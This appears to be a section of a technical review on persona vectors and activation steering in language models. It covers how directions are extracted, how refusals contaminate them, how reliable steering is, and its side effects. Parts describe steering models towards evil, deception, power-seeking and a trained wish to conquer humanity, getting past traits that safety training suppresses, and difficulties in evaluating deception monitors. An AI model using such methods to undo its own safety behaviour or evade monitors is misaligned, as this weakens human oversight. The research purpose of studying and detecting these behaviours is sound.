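neutral mean = (0.5, 1, −0.5)

v = (1.5, 0, 1)

The length of v, written |v|, is √(1.5² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.80. The second entry of v is zero because the two sets don't differ there.

To measure how sycophantic a new activation h is, the researcher projects it onto v:

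projection = (h · v) / |v|

For h = (1, 2, 0), the projection is 1.5 / 1.80 = 0.83. This number is hard to interpret without reference points. The neutral mean projects to 0.14 and the sycophantic mean to 1.94, so h lies nearly two fifths of the way from the neutral mean to the sycophantic one. Some researchers, including Sun and Zhang, skip the division and report h · v, which is 1.5 here. Skipping it doesn't change how responses rank along one direction, but it makes scores from different traits or layers hard to compare, because their vectors differ in length.

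Steering uses the same vector:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 1, the activation becomes (2.5, 2, 1), with its second entry unchanged, and its projection rises by the length of v, from 0.83 to 2.63. A coefficient of 1 moves the neutral mean exactly onto the sycophantic mean, but this h was already partly sycophantic, so it ends up beyond the sycophantic mean. With α = −1, the projection falls to −0.97, well below the neutral mean, where the researcher may have no examples.

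The researcher repeats the addition for every token the model generates. Lu and colleagues add their vector at every token position, including those in the prompt. Hahm and colleagues add theirs only to the latest token at each step, which leaves all but the last token of the prompt unsteered. Steering the whole prompt also changes how the model processes the question, so the two procedures may have different effects at the same coefficient.

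SYNC also describes training the vector instead of computing it by subtraction. Training adjusts v until the steered model gives more probability to the responses that show the persona and less to their counterparts. This targets the model's output directly, whereas a difference in means may pick up a pattern that correlates with the trait but doesn't cause it. But unlike subtraction, it needs a training run for each persona.

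A longer v, which means the two sets are further apart, may not steer the model better. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found essentially no relationship between separation and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (a correlation of −0.045). They describe the separation in one place as a gap between activations and in another as a gap between trait scores, so it isn't entirely clear which one they tested. Adding examples did help the model tolerate stronger steering before its answers deteriorated, even though the activations of the two sets moved closer together on average.

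Random variation explains why the gap can shrink while the direction improves. With d entries per activation, a standard deviation of s in each entry, and n independent responses per side, chance alone contributes about

√(2ds² / n)

to the length of v. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Geng and colleagues used, has 3,584 entries per activation. If s is 1, chance contributes a length of about 27 with ten responses per side and 3.8 with 500. A vector from a small sample can therefore be long mainly because it is noisy. In practice the noise falls more slowly than this, because several responses to one question tend to resemble each other.

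### What to subtract

Angell and colleagues subtract the average for an ordinary prompt that tells the model to be helpful. So does *BILLY* (2025), which merges the directions of several professions in order to make a model's writing more creative. Wu and Henriksson subtract the average for the opposite trait, and so do Lu and colleagues when they map traits instead of roles. An opposite contrast adds a second difference to the first:

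sycophantic − candid = (sycophantic − neutral) + (neutral − candid)

If candour and sycophancy are opposite ends of one line, the second part only makes v longer. Otherwise, it mixes another trait into v. Suppose candid responses average (0.5, 3, −0.5), where the second entry tracks bluntness, so that the direction becomes (1.5, −2, 1). Steering along it makes the model less blunt as well as more sycophantic, and an answer that is gentle but not sycophantic gets a higher sycophancy score than a neutral one.

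Sun and Zhang found signs that altruism and selfishness are not opposite ends of a single direction. They extracted a direction by contrasting altruistic prompts with selfish ones, but the model's responses under selfish prompts had much the same projections onto it as responses under no prompt. When choosing how much of $100 to give away, the model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with a coefficient of 3. Negative steering lowered its offers slightly at first, but beyond −2 they rose again. The model was already fairly selfish by default, which could explain why the initial drop was small, but not why offers later rose. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a study of safety tests for models with assigned personalities, gets its direction for low conscientiousness by reversing the one for high conscientiousness. This assumes that the two are opposite ends of a single direction, which needs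 to be tested for each trait.

A neutral contrast has a different impurity, because the model plays a character on one side of the subtraction and is the ordinary Assistant on the other. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis comes from almost the same contrast, averaged over many roles. A sycophancy direction made with a neutral contrast may therefore include a general component for leaving the Assistant persona, whatever the new character is like. With an opposite contrast, the model plays a character on both sides, so much of that component should cancel. The neutral contrast is better for reproducing everything that changes when the model becomes a flatterer, while the opposite contrast is better for measuring flattery in models that are already playing other characters.

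The prompt can name the trait, a character known for it, or both. This choice affects both how often the prompt works and the direction it produces. Geng and colleagues compared the three kinds of prompt on 220 traits for which all three gave a usable direction. The correlation with the volunteers' ratings of fictional characters was 0.635 with trait words alone, 0.707 with characters alone and 0.775 with both.

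However, a character's name can bring in unrelated material. Geng and colleagues use Petyr Baelish, a scheming courtier in *Game of Thrones*, as one of their characters for cunning, and a direction based on him alone might also pick up something about medieval courts. They reduce this risk by pairing the five characters with the highest ratings with the five with the lowest and averaging across the pairs. The direction from one pair had a median correlation of 0.747 with the average from the other four, so a single pair's direction would contain a fair amount of material specific to its characters.

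### When the model refuses the persona

A model may decline to play the part. This is unlikely with flattery but a real problem with cruelty or malice. If the refusals stay in the set, they enter the trait average. With a fraction f of refusals among the trait responses, the subtraction gives:

v = (1 − f)(trait − neutral) + f(refusal − neutral)

The second term is a problem because leaving refusals in the trait set accidentally adds something like a refusal direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which tries to replace flat refusals with constructive alternatives, uses nearly the same subtraction to find a refusal direction on purpose. It subtracts the average activation for harmful requests that the model answered from the average for those it refused.

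The earlier example shows how much damage this can do. Keep the same trait and neutral means, let refusals average (0.5, 4, −0.5), and suppose the model refuses 40% of the time. The direction changes from (1.5, 0, 1) to (0.9, 1.2, 0.6). Its largest entry is now the second one, which has nothing to do with the trait. These are the projections onto the contaminated direction:

| Average response | Projection |
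|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 |
| Shows the trait | 2.04 |
| Refusal | 3.06 |

A monitor based on this direction would score a polite refusal higher than the behaviour it was meant to detect. Steering with +v would make the model refuse more, so a tester might conclude that the model can't be made to show the trait. Subtracting v to suppress the trait would also weaken refusals, which could make the model less safe.

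Filtering removes outright refusals, because they score low for the trait or the judge marks them as refusals. Borderline answers are harder to filter. For example, a cruel answer that opens with a disclaimer might score 55 and stay in. One way to handle such cases is to compute separate vectors for full and partial performances of a role, as Lu and colleagues do.

Geng and colleagues tested several filter thresholds on 112 traits with enough responses. The threshold hardly mattered in the range they tested: requiring scores within 30, 20 or 10 points of the intended end gave correlations with the volunteers' ratings of 0.864, 0.865 and 0.850. But all of these responses had already passed the loosest filter, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened with refusals left in. It would be more informative to extract each direction with and without the filter and compare the two,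 especially for harmful traits.

If the model refuses most of the cruel prompts, the responses left after filtering come from the questions and wordings that didn't trigger a refusal, so the direction may represent a mild form of cruelty. The average is also noisy if only ten responses remain, the minimum that Geng and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both accept.

Refusals among the negative responses have the reverse effect. Hahm and colleagues use negative prompts to elicit either a contrasting behaviour, such as choosing eagles over owls, or a refusal to choose. If many of these responses are refusals, v will partly encode willingness to answer. Using a different answer as the contrast, rather than a refusal, avoids this.

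When refusals have already contaminated a direction, it may be possible to subtract them out. Given a refusal direction u, the corrected direction is:

v − ((v · u) / |u|²) u

In the example, u is (0, 3, 0) and the result is (0.9, 0, 0.6), which points the same way as the original (1.5, 0, 1) but is shorter. Hahm and colleagues used this formula for a different purpose, to check whether the directions for two behaviours overlapped. The correction works perfectly here because refusal and the trait are perpendicular. If they overlap in a real model, it will also remove part of the trait, so filtering is the better remedy.

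### Tokens, layers and strength

Averaging over the response is the usual choice, but some researchers take a single token. Wu and Henriksson's software computes three versions of the vector, from the average over the response, the average over the prompt, and the last token of the prompt. They used the response average in their experiments. At the last prompt token, the model has processed the instructions but hasn't written anything, so a vector from there can't pick up the style of the answer or anything that develops during it. The best position for detecting a behaviour may also differ from the best one for steering it.

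Persona Non Grata extracts each trait's direction from 200 ready-made pairs of sentences, matched for length, topic and grammar, using the activation at each sentence's last token. The model only reads the sentences, so it has no opportunity to refuse, and the matching removes many irrelevant differences. But a direction extracted from text the model reads may represent the idea of a trait more than the model's own tendency to show it, and the last token's activation summarises a sentence less fully than an average over its tokens does.

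The procedure gives a separate v for each layer, so the researcher has to choose where to steer. Wu and Henriksson used the midpoint of each model for every trait, because earlier work had the most success with middle layers. A vector added near the end has few layers left to act on it. Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Geng and colleagues tried a range of layers in the same model and found the closest match to the volunteers' ratings at layer 20 for all three types of prompt. This suggests where the model represents traits most as people do, but they didn't steer the model, so it doesn't show where steering works best.

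Using a fixed layer is simpler than searching across layers, which finds stronger effects but leaves more room for chance results and so needs more care. Hahm and colleagues searched all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B, and Angell and colleagues chose the layer and the steering coefficient together.

Steering coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because researchers scale their vectors differently. Persona Non Grata rescales each vector to length one, while Wu and Henriksson leave theirs unscaled. For the example vector v, which has length 1.80, a coefficient of 2 moves an activation by about 3.6 without rescaling and by 2 with it. Lu and colleagues set the strength relative to the average length of the activations at that layer, measured on ordinary chats. This makes comparisons between models more meaningful, because the same push disturbs short activations more than long ones.

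Dividing v by its length also discards the size of the difference that the prompts produced. With an unscaled v, setting α = 1 reproduces that difference. After normalisation, a given α adds a vector of the same size for every trait, even one whose prompts barely changed the activations.

Wu and Henriksson's results show why the scaling matters for interpretation. They used a coefficient of 2 for every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, steering towards the seven traits changed the quality of short answers by an average of 0.172 in the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, but by only 0.021 in the 32-billion-parameter version. The larger model may be more robust, but it may also have been steered less strongly relative to the size of its activations. We can't distinguish these explanations from the coefficient alone.

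### Checking a direction

A researcher should test a direction on questions that weren't used to extract it, because it could score well on the original twenty by encoding something about those questions. Hahm and colleagues use separate questions for extraction and evaluation. Geng and colleagues made the test harder by also changing the kind of text. They projected dialogue from 256 fictional characters who had not appeared in the extraction prompts, rather than more answers from the model. Across all 385 traits, the median correlation between a character's projections and the volunteers' ratings was 0.328, which is modest but clearly better than chance. The directions tended to fail for characters whose way of speaking hides their personality, such as the blunt but loyal Little John.

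The layer and coefficient should be chosen on separate held-out questions, because the best of many settings will look better than it really is. Hahm and colleagues trained a model on documents about a character who loves both owls and acacia trees, then steered it towards owls and asked for its favourite tree. They tested each combination of layer and coefficient with ten answers, and in the best one the model chose the acacia 60% of the time. If the true rate were 30% at each of 100 independent settings, at least one would reach 60% about 99 times in 100, so the 60% is probably too high. The evidence that the effect exists is stronger, because the same search in a model that was not trained on those documents never produced a preference for acacias.

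Steering with random vectors of the same length as v shows how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the model. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the cosine similarity between v and a random vector is typically about 0.02, so the random vector gives an equally large push with almost no movement along v. If the random vector also raises the sycophancy score, the increase is weak evidence of sycophancy. Wu and Henriksson's results show why this baseline is needed. Steering their smaller Qwen model towards the opposite of any of the seven traits, including towards "factual" and "serious", lowered the quality of its answers, and they conclude that persona vectors often act as general disturbances instead of controlled changes of style.

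Random vectors may be too weak a baseline, though, because a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A stricter test would shuffle the labels, so that both groups contain a mix of sycophantic and neutral responses, and repeat the subtraction. The resulting vector reflects ordinary differences between responses. Averaging over mixed groups tends to make this vector short, so the researcher would need to rescale it to the length of v before steering.

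The procedure also depends on the judge, which first selects the responses and often scores the results. Researchers can compare its verdicts with people's. Lu and colleagues found 91.6% agreement between a harmfulness judge and a human on 200 responses. Personality is harder to judge. Geng and colleagues' four annotators agreed with each other on 76% of responses and with the judge on 73%, so the judge did about as well as another annotator would have. Annotators should not know which prompt produced a response, and Geng and colleagues withheld this from theirs.

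A second judge model is a cheaper check. Hahm and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rescore 4,800 responses from their training experiments, which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored first. The main pattern was the same. It is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but all three models could share a bias toward certain kinds of language.

Sun and Zhang found such a weakness by comparing what the steered model did with what it wrote. They had used GPT-4.1-mini both to filter the extraction responses and to rate the results. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could pay compensation, strong steering towards altruism tripled the judge's ratings but raised the payment by only half. In some games, steering towards forgiveness raised the ratings but reduced the money the model sent to the player who had betrayed it. The model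 wrote about rebuilding trust, which the judge rated as highly forgiving.

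## How reliably does steering produce the behaviour?

Steered answers may not show the intended trait, or they may stop making sense. Bas and Novak ran the broadest test for both problems. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards each of their 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

For most behaviours, the trait score peaked at a low or moderate steering coefficient and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest coefficients. This probably explains the decline in the trait score, because a judge will find little flattery, for example, in an answer that has become repetitive. For a few behaviours, mostly formatting habits, the trait score kept rising with stronger steering.

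The results also depended heavily on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak compared steering with simply telling the same model to play the part:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

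Their explanation is that steering changes a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. To imitate Marie Curie convincingly, a model needs facts about radium, and adding a vector doesn't retrieve them. However, they steered only at layer 15, and another layer might work better for public figures.

For misalignment behaviours, steering scored an average of 1.9 points higher than prompting, a difference too small to mean much without error bars. Results varied widely between behaviours. Hallucination scores were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, but scores for the psychopathic trait were lower.

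Another problem with this comparison is that Bas and Novak treated refusals as missing data, so the averages cover only the answers that weren't refusals. If the prompted model refused half the requests to be deceptive and complied fully with the rest, it would get the same score as if it had complied fully with all of them. For behaviours that post-training suppresses, the refusal rate may be the biggest difference between the two methods.

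### The cost in coherence

Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. The steering averages cover all trials, including those with coefficients strong enough to ruin the text, so a researcher who chose the coefficient carefully would lose less coherence and relevance. But it isn't clear how coherent the answers that produced the misalignment score of 71.3 were.

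*Steering at the Source* measured coherence at different steering coefficients for six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the vector to bring out a trait reduced coherence at smaller coefficients, and more steeply, than subtracting it to suppress the trait. The paper attributes this to strong amplification pushing the model far from the text it normally produces. If so, eliciting trained-away behaviours should be among the most damaging to coherence, since the model hardly ever produces them.

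Common benchmarks don't detect this damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the written answers had become incoherent. The method in *PERSONA* hardly steered the model on MMLU, because it sets its coefficients for each question and set them near zero on that test. *PERSONA* nevertheless cites the nearly unchanged score (0.70 with steering, 0.71 without) as evidence that the method preserves a model's abilities.

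How far steering can move a trait also depends on where the model starts. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, gave three steered models a questionnaire on eight styles of thinking and judging. They discarded any setting at which a model completed less than 80% of the task. The unsteered models scored between 64 and 90 out of 100. In 21 of the 24 combinations of model and style, steering could lower the score further than it could raise it. Llama's score for "extroverted feeling", for example, started at 81.6 and could fall to 39.7 but rise only to 92.4. A suppressed behaviour starts near zero, so it has plenty of room to rise, but only at settings that make the model less coherent.

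### Do traits that conflict with alignment training resist?

Bas and Novak conclude that misalignment behaviours are among the easiest to steer. PERSONA found that at least one such trait hardly moved. It steered Qwen2.5-7B towards ten traits, the two ends of each of the five standard personality dimensions. Three judge models from different companies gave very similar scores. These are some of the first judge's:

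| Trait | Unsteered | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

The unsteered model was rarely careless or self-interested, so both traits looked suppressed. But steering with a coefficient of 1 raised carelessness by 81.0 points and self-interest by only 4.9. PERSONA attributes the difference to safety training, which it says resists antisocial traits such as self-interest but doesn't directly target carelessness.

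This explanation is hard to test because the paper infers which traits training resists from the same scores the explanation is meant to account for. The paper is also inconsistent about carelessness, which it lists among the traits that conflict with safety training when discussing Llama 3 8B. In that model, steering reached 4.80 out of 5 for carelessness and 4.75 for antagonism, which is at the same end of its scale as self-interest. The paper presents these scores as steering overcoming alignment constraints.

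Differences between models could explain the disagreement, but neither Llama nor Qwen is generally easier to steer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found Qwen easier to steer than Llama towards three harmful traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). When they adjusted the steering strength to keep coherence at 80, ordinary steering gave an average trait score of 74.8 in Qwen2.5-7B and 49.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Among the eight styles that Zai and colleagues tested, "extroverted thinking" moved least in Llama 3.1 8B and most in Qwen3-8B.

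Another possible explanation is that the two studies tested different traits. Bas and Novak's misalignment group includes narcissism and power-seeking but not plain self-interest. Still, conflict with alignment training may not be what makes a trait hard to bring out. *Steering at the Source* calculated the average trait score that steering could reach in Qwen2.5-7B while keeping coherence at 80 or above. With the usual method, the score was 14.3 for evil, 22.7 for sycophancy and 17.8 for humour. Developers have little reason to train humour away, yet it was about as hard to bring out as the two harmful traits.

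These scores are also far below the 74.8 that Heyman and Vandeputte report for the same model. Much of the gap probably comes from the measure, because one study averages over all coherence levels from 80 upwards and the other takes the trait score at exactly 80. When Heyman and Vandeputte required steered answers to match the higher coherence of prompted answers, their score fell to 34.8. How resistant a trait appears therefore depends on how much coherence the researcher requires.

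The results also depend on steering strength. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 increased nervousness from 45.6 to 96.8, so it would have seemed moderately steerable if testing had stopped at 1. Self-interest also rose faster between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1, but PERSONA didn't test coefficients above 2. Bas and Novak tested coefficients up to 20, although coefficients for different vectors aren't directly comparable.

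The layer can matter even more. With a coefficient of 1, carelessness scored 9.0 at layer 10, 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. Testing only layer 15 would have made carelessness look resistant to steering. Self-interest stayed below 11 at all five layers that PERSONA compared, so the choice of layer is less likely to explain its low scores.

The remaining possible explanation is a problem with extracting the vector. If Qwen hardly acted selfishly when prompted to, the vector would be short or noisy, and steering with it would have little effect. Knowing the vector's length and how many selfish responses were used to compute it would help settle this.

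*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It audits open-weight models and sorts their traits into natural (shown by default), steerable, and intractable (the standard procedure can't extract a direction). It also found that a model can still be capable of showing an intractable trait, so the extraction procedure may be at fault. Resistance to steering is therefore weak evidence that post-training has removed a behaviour.

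### Why one vector can fail or backfire

Even when steering raises the average score, it can make the behaviour less likely on some inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested this on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's personality and conduct. For each set, it extracted a direction from 250 questions and measured on 500 others how much steering shifted the model's preference towards the answer that shows the behaviour. On about a third of the questions, steering shifted the preference away from that answer. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

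This can happen because the vector is an average. Suppose that three training questions give the following differences between the activation for the sycophantic answer and the activation for the other answer:

(4, 0), (1, 3), (−2, 0)

The average of the three differences is v = (1, 1), and their dot products with v are 4, 4 and −2. Adding v therefore moves the model towards the sycophantic answer on the first two questions and away from it on the third.

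The study measures this kind of disagreement by taking the cosine similarity between each question's difference and the average. Behaviours with higher similarities showed larger steering effects and fewer reversals. A second predictor is how well the two groups of examples separate when projected onto v:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average projections for examples with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances of those projections. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, then d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, then d′ is 1, and about one in six examples without the behaviour has a higher projection than the average example with it. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with a higher d′.

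This is compatible with Bas and Novak's finding that wider separation didn't improve steering, because they measured only the difference between the averages and ignored the spread. Two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap a great deal.

More data is unlikely to make steering more reliable, because about 150 questions were enough to give a stable direction for most of the 36 behaviours. Changing the prompts didn't help much either. The study tried seven ways of prompting the model for the training examples, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. The study concludes that a single straight line is a poor approximation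 of how the model represents some behaviours.

These tests used a 2023 model and measured one-token answers. A persona vector acts on every token of a long response, so an error it causes at one token might be corrected later or might lead to more errors. Reversal rates may therefore be quite different for free-form answers.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests a way to predict how well steering will work before trying it. The method applies the model's final step, which converts activations into token probabilities, at earlier layers and measures how often this already gives the correct next token. Across 24 pairs of concepts with matched formats, the highest rate at any layer predicted the strength of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

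Billa also trains a small network to recover the answer from the activations. If the network fails, the layer doesn't yet represent the concept, and no steering method should work there. If the network succeeds but the model's own conversion fails, the information is present, but in a form that adding a vector can't easily use. If the conversion succeeds, ordinary steering should work. For capital cities in Gemma 2 2B, the network recovered every answer at its best layer, while the conversion recovered at most 28%.

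In that model, the conversion recovered no answers in the first 16 layers for any of five types of task. Steering at the middle layer, the usual choice, had little or no effect. Billa could make the model answer "Paris" instead of "London" only by steering at a later layer. This may also help explain why carelessness changed much more at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B than at layer 15.

The method isn't yet a reliable guide for persona traits. When Billa compared more varied tasks, with different formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. Sycophancy and malice also differ from each other in many ways, and neither corresponds to a single token.

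### Varying the push from token to token

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, but a persona prompt's effect varies from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte ran responses that a model had written under a persona prompt back through the model, with and without the prompt. They then subtracted the activations to measure how strongly the prompt acts at each token. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others.

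They therefore trained a replacement for the prompt that sets the strength separately for each token:

h′ = h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = max(0, h · w + b)

The function λ sets how much of v to add based on the current activation. It adds nothing when h · w + b is negative. Training adjusts v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones, both at the steered layer and at later layers. A researcher can still use α to control the overall strength.

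Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, adjusting α to bring coherence to 80 each time. These are the average trait scores when steering at one layer:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, constant strength | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| Trained vector, strength varies by token | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |

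The share of the improvement that comes from varying the steering strength across tokens differs by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the vector accounts for 39 of the 49 points gained, and varying the strength adds the other 10. In Qwen, training alone made the score slightly worse, and the whole gain came from varying the strength. When steered answers had to match the higher coherence of prompted answers, the token-varying method scored 74.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 95.7 for prompting.

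Steering at every layer closed this gap. When the strength varied by token, it scored 96.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and beat prompting in all three models, though by only about a point in the two Llama models. A constant strength did nearly as well, scoring 91.3 in Llama 3.1 8B and slightly outperforming the varying strength in Llama 3.2 3B. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers can redistribute constant steering to the appropriate tokens.

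Training steering to imitate a prompt has limits. Gemma 2 9B followed formatting instructions, such as how many sections to write, 85.7% of the time when prompted and 71.9% of the time under the best steering method. The training also needs responses in which the prompt succeeded, because Heyman and Vandeputte removed those that scored low for the trait or for coherence. If a model refuses to play a character at all, no examples are left to train on. The method should therefore help most with traits that a persona prompt can already bring out.

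### Steering only a few attention heads

*Steering at the Source* keeps the difference-in-means vector but adds it in a different place. The residual stream carries everything the model is processing, including facts, grammar and the user's instructions. The paper hypothesises that adding a vector there also amplifies patterns unrelated to the persona, so it looks for the components that introduce the persona and steers only those.

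The paper first extracts a persona direction at many points in the model and tracks how it changes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction shifts sharply after one attention layer and then changes little. The paper then scores each attention head in that layer by how much it contributes to the layer's persona direction. The same three heads scored highest for all six traits. Switching off the highest-scoring heads greatly weakened the personas that prompts produce, with little effect on coherence or MMLU scores. This suggests that persona prompts depend on these heads too.

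The paper compared places to steer by the best average trait score each could reach with coherence of at least 80. It tested both amplifying and suppressing each of six traits, which made 12 tests per model. Steering the three heads, which are a different set in each model, gave the best result in 11 tests in Qwen2.5-7B and 9 in Llama 3.1 8B. For amplifying humour in Qwen, it reached a score of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual method.

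The three exceptions in Llama were the attempts to amplify evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the traits most relevant here. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, compared with 56.3 for adding the vector to the residual stream just after the attention layer and 26.4 for adding it at the usual place, further along the stream. The paper interprets this to mean that harmful responses involve more than style and depend on a wider set of components. If so, steering style heads might make a model sound malicious without making it choose harmful actions.

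### Side effects on other behaviours

If two persona directions overlap, steering along one also moves the activations along the other. PERSONA tested this with nervousness and carelessness, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.601 in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering towards nervousness with a coefficient of 2 raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. The increase in carelessness was about 18% of the increase in nervousness, much less than one might expect from the overlap.

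PERSONA also found that the side effects of steering can add up. Steering towards inventiveness alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points, and steering towards nervousness alone raised it by 7.7. Steering towards both raised it by 8.4, the sum of the two. This result covers only one combination at a modest strength.

Another of its tests provides only weak evidence that steering one trait leaves others unchanged. PERSONA held steering towards an outgoing personality constant, varied the steering for compassion, and found that extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points. However, the model was already so compassionate that its agreeableness score could move by only about 13 points. With such a small effect on agreeableness, a side effect on extraversion would be hard to detect.

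*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that combining two traits caused interference only when both were in its steerable group. Traits that the model already shows by default remained stable. Zai and colleagues give one reason why simply adding two vectors may fall short. For each of 12 pairs of thinking styles, they extracted a combined vector directly, using characters who scored high or low on both styles, and then tried to rebuild it from the two styles' separate vectors. Those two vectors approximated the combined vector better than unrelated ones did, but left a substantial part of it unexplained.

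Side effects can make a vector useless for its purpose. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested whether steering towards one ethical framework favours it over a rival, and no setting met the study's preset standard of usefulness. Steering barely affected coherence and left refusals unchanged, so damaged text can't explain the failure. A test that scored only the intended framework might have counted the same vectors as successful.

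Steering can also change a model's refusals. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) concludes that persona vectors may partly overlap with a model's refusal behaviour. In its experiments, steering mostly made the models safer, but sycophancy steering in Llama was an exception.

Besides overlap between directions, training can link two behaviours so that steering towards one also produces the other. Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character studies quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Steering towards an interest in quantum mechanics led the model to express the wish for conquest in up to 90% of answers. Another character explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Steering towards the duck style led the model to discourage friendships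 in up to 70% of answers.

Hahm and colleagues then removed any overlap by subtracting the second behaviour's direction from the first's. The side effects still reached 80% and 60%. The model had apparently learned that the two behaviours belong to one character, so steering towards one could bring out the other. The steering figures come from the best of many settings, so they are probably too high, but ordinary prompts had the same side effect. When asked only for the first behaviour, the model also showed the second in 47% of answers for the quantum character and 45% for the duck, while a model that hadn't been trained on the documents never did so with the same prompts.

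This could also happen with characters from ordinary pretraining text, where flattery might often go with dishonesty or ambition. A tester who steers towards one trait should therefore also score several others, especially those that tend to appear in the same characters.

### Newer and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models released in 2024. Bas and Novak tested only Llama 3.1 8B, and PERSONA's clearest evidence of resistance comes from Qwen2.5-7B. The main results on token-varying steering and attention heads come from 2024 models with three to nine billion parameters. Three studies included newer models. Zai and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B from 2025, *Steering at the Source* ran additional checks on larger 2025 models, and Hahm and colleagues used a 2026 model with nine billion parameters.

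In the paper's additional checks, Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model also had heads that contribute strongly to personas, but these were spread over several layers. According to the paper, larger models may distribute a function more widely, which could make steering a few heads less simple as models grow. The two models also differ from the earlier ones in design, so size may not be the reason.

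Other evidence on model size is mixed. Billa tested five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the number of steerable concepts rose with size from 5 to 9 out of 23, levelling off after 2.8 billion. In PERSONA's role-playing test on Qwen2.5 models, a judge preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones 78.4% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 83.4% with 7 billion and 85.4% with 14 billion. But Wu and Henriksson found that the same coefficient changed answer quality much less in a 32-billion-parameter model than in a small one.

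Steering can work in larger models. Wang and colleagues used it to elicit malicious answers from GPT-4o, and Lu and colleagues used it to move a 70-billion-parameter Llama model away from the Assistant persona. But neither study measured how often steering fails across many traits and inputs. A better test would repeat the comparison of 50 behaviours on a large open-weight model from 2026, count refusals as failures, hold coherence fixed and search for the best layer for each behaviour.

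## Does the direction capture the behaviour or an imitation of it?

Even when steering reliably produces a trait, the direction may not represent the misbehaviour that worries developers. It comes from a model that a researcher told to play a villain, so it may represent villainy as films and novels show it, with threats and gloating. A model that misbehaved on its own might use a different internal pattern and sound ordinary. A monitor based on the role-played pattern would then detect acted villainy but miss a politely worded fraud.

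Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this objection about deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a deception detector requires examples that clearly are or aren't deceptive, and they argue that role-play doesn't provide them. Actors and novelists knowingly produce falsehoods but expect their audience to recognise fiction, and a model playing a liar may also not be trying to mislead anyone. In one honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were secure, which the test counts as dishonest. But it also described its rigid posture and steady voice between the lines of dialogue, as a novelist would.

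Models also seem to be bad at playing subtly wicked characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, while judge models deducted points for lapses from the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with most of the drop between flawed but good characters (3.14) and selfish ones (2.71). The models struggled most with traits such as deceitfulness and manipulativeness, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. A direction for manipulativeness extracted from such performances might mostly represent hostility. Filtering could make this worse, because a judge that scores how strongly a response shows a trait will tend to rate blatant examples higher.

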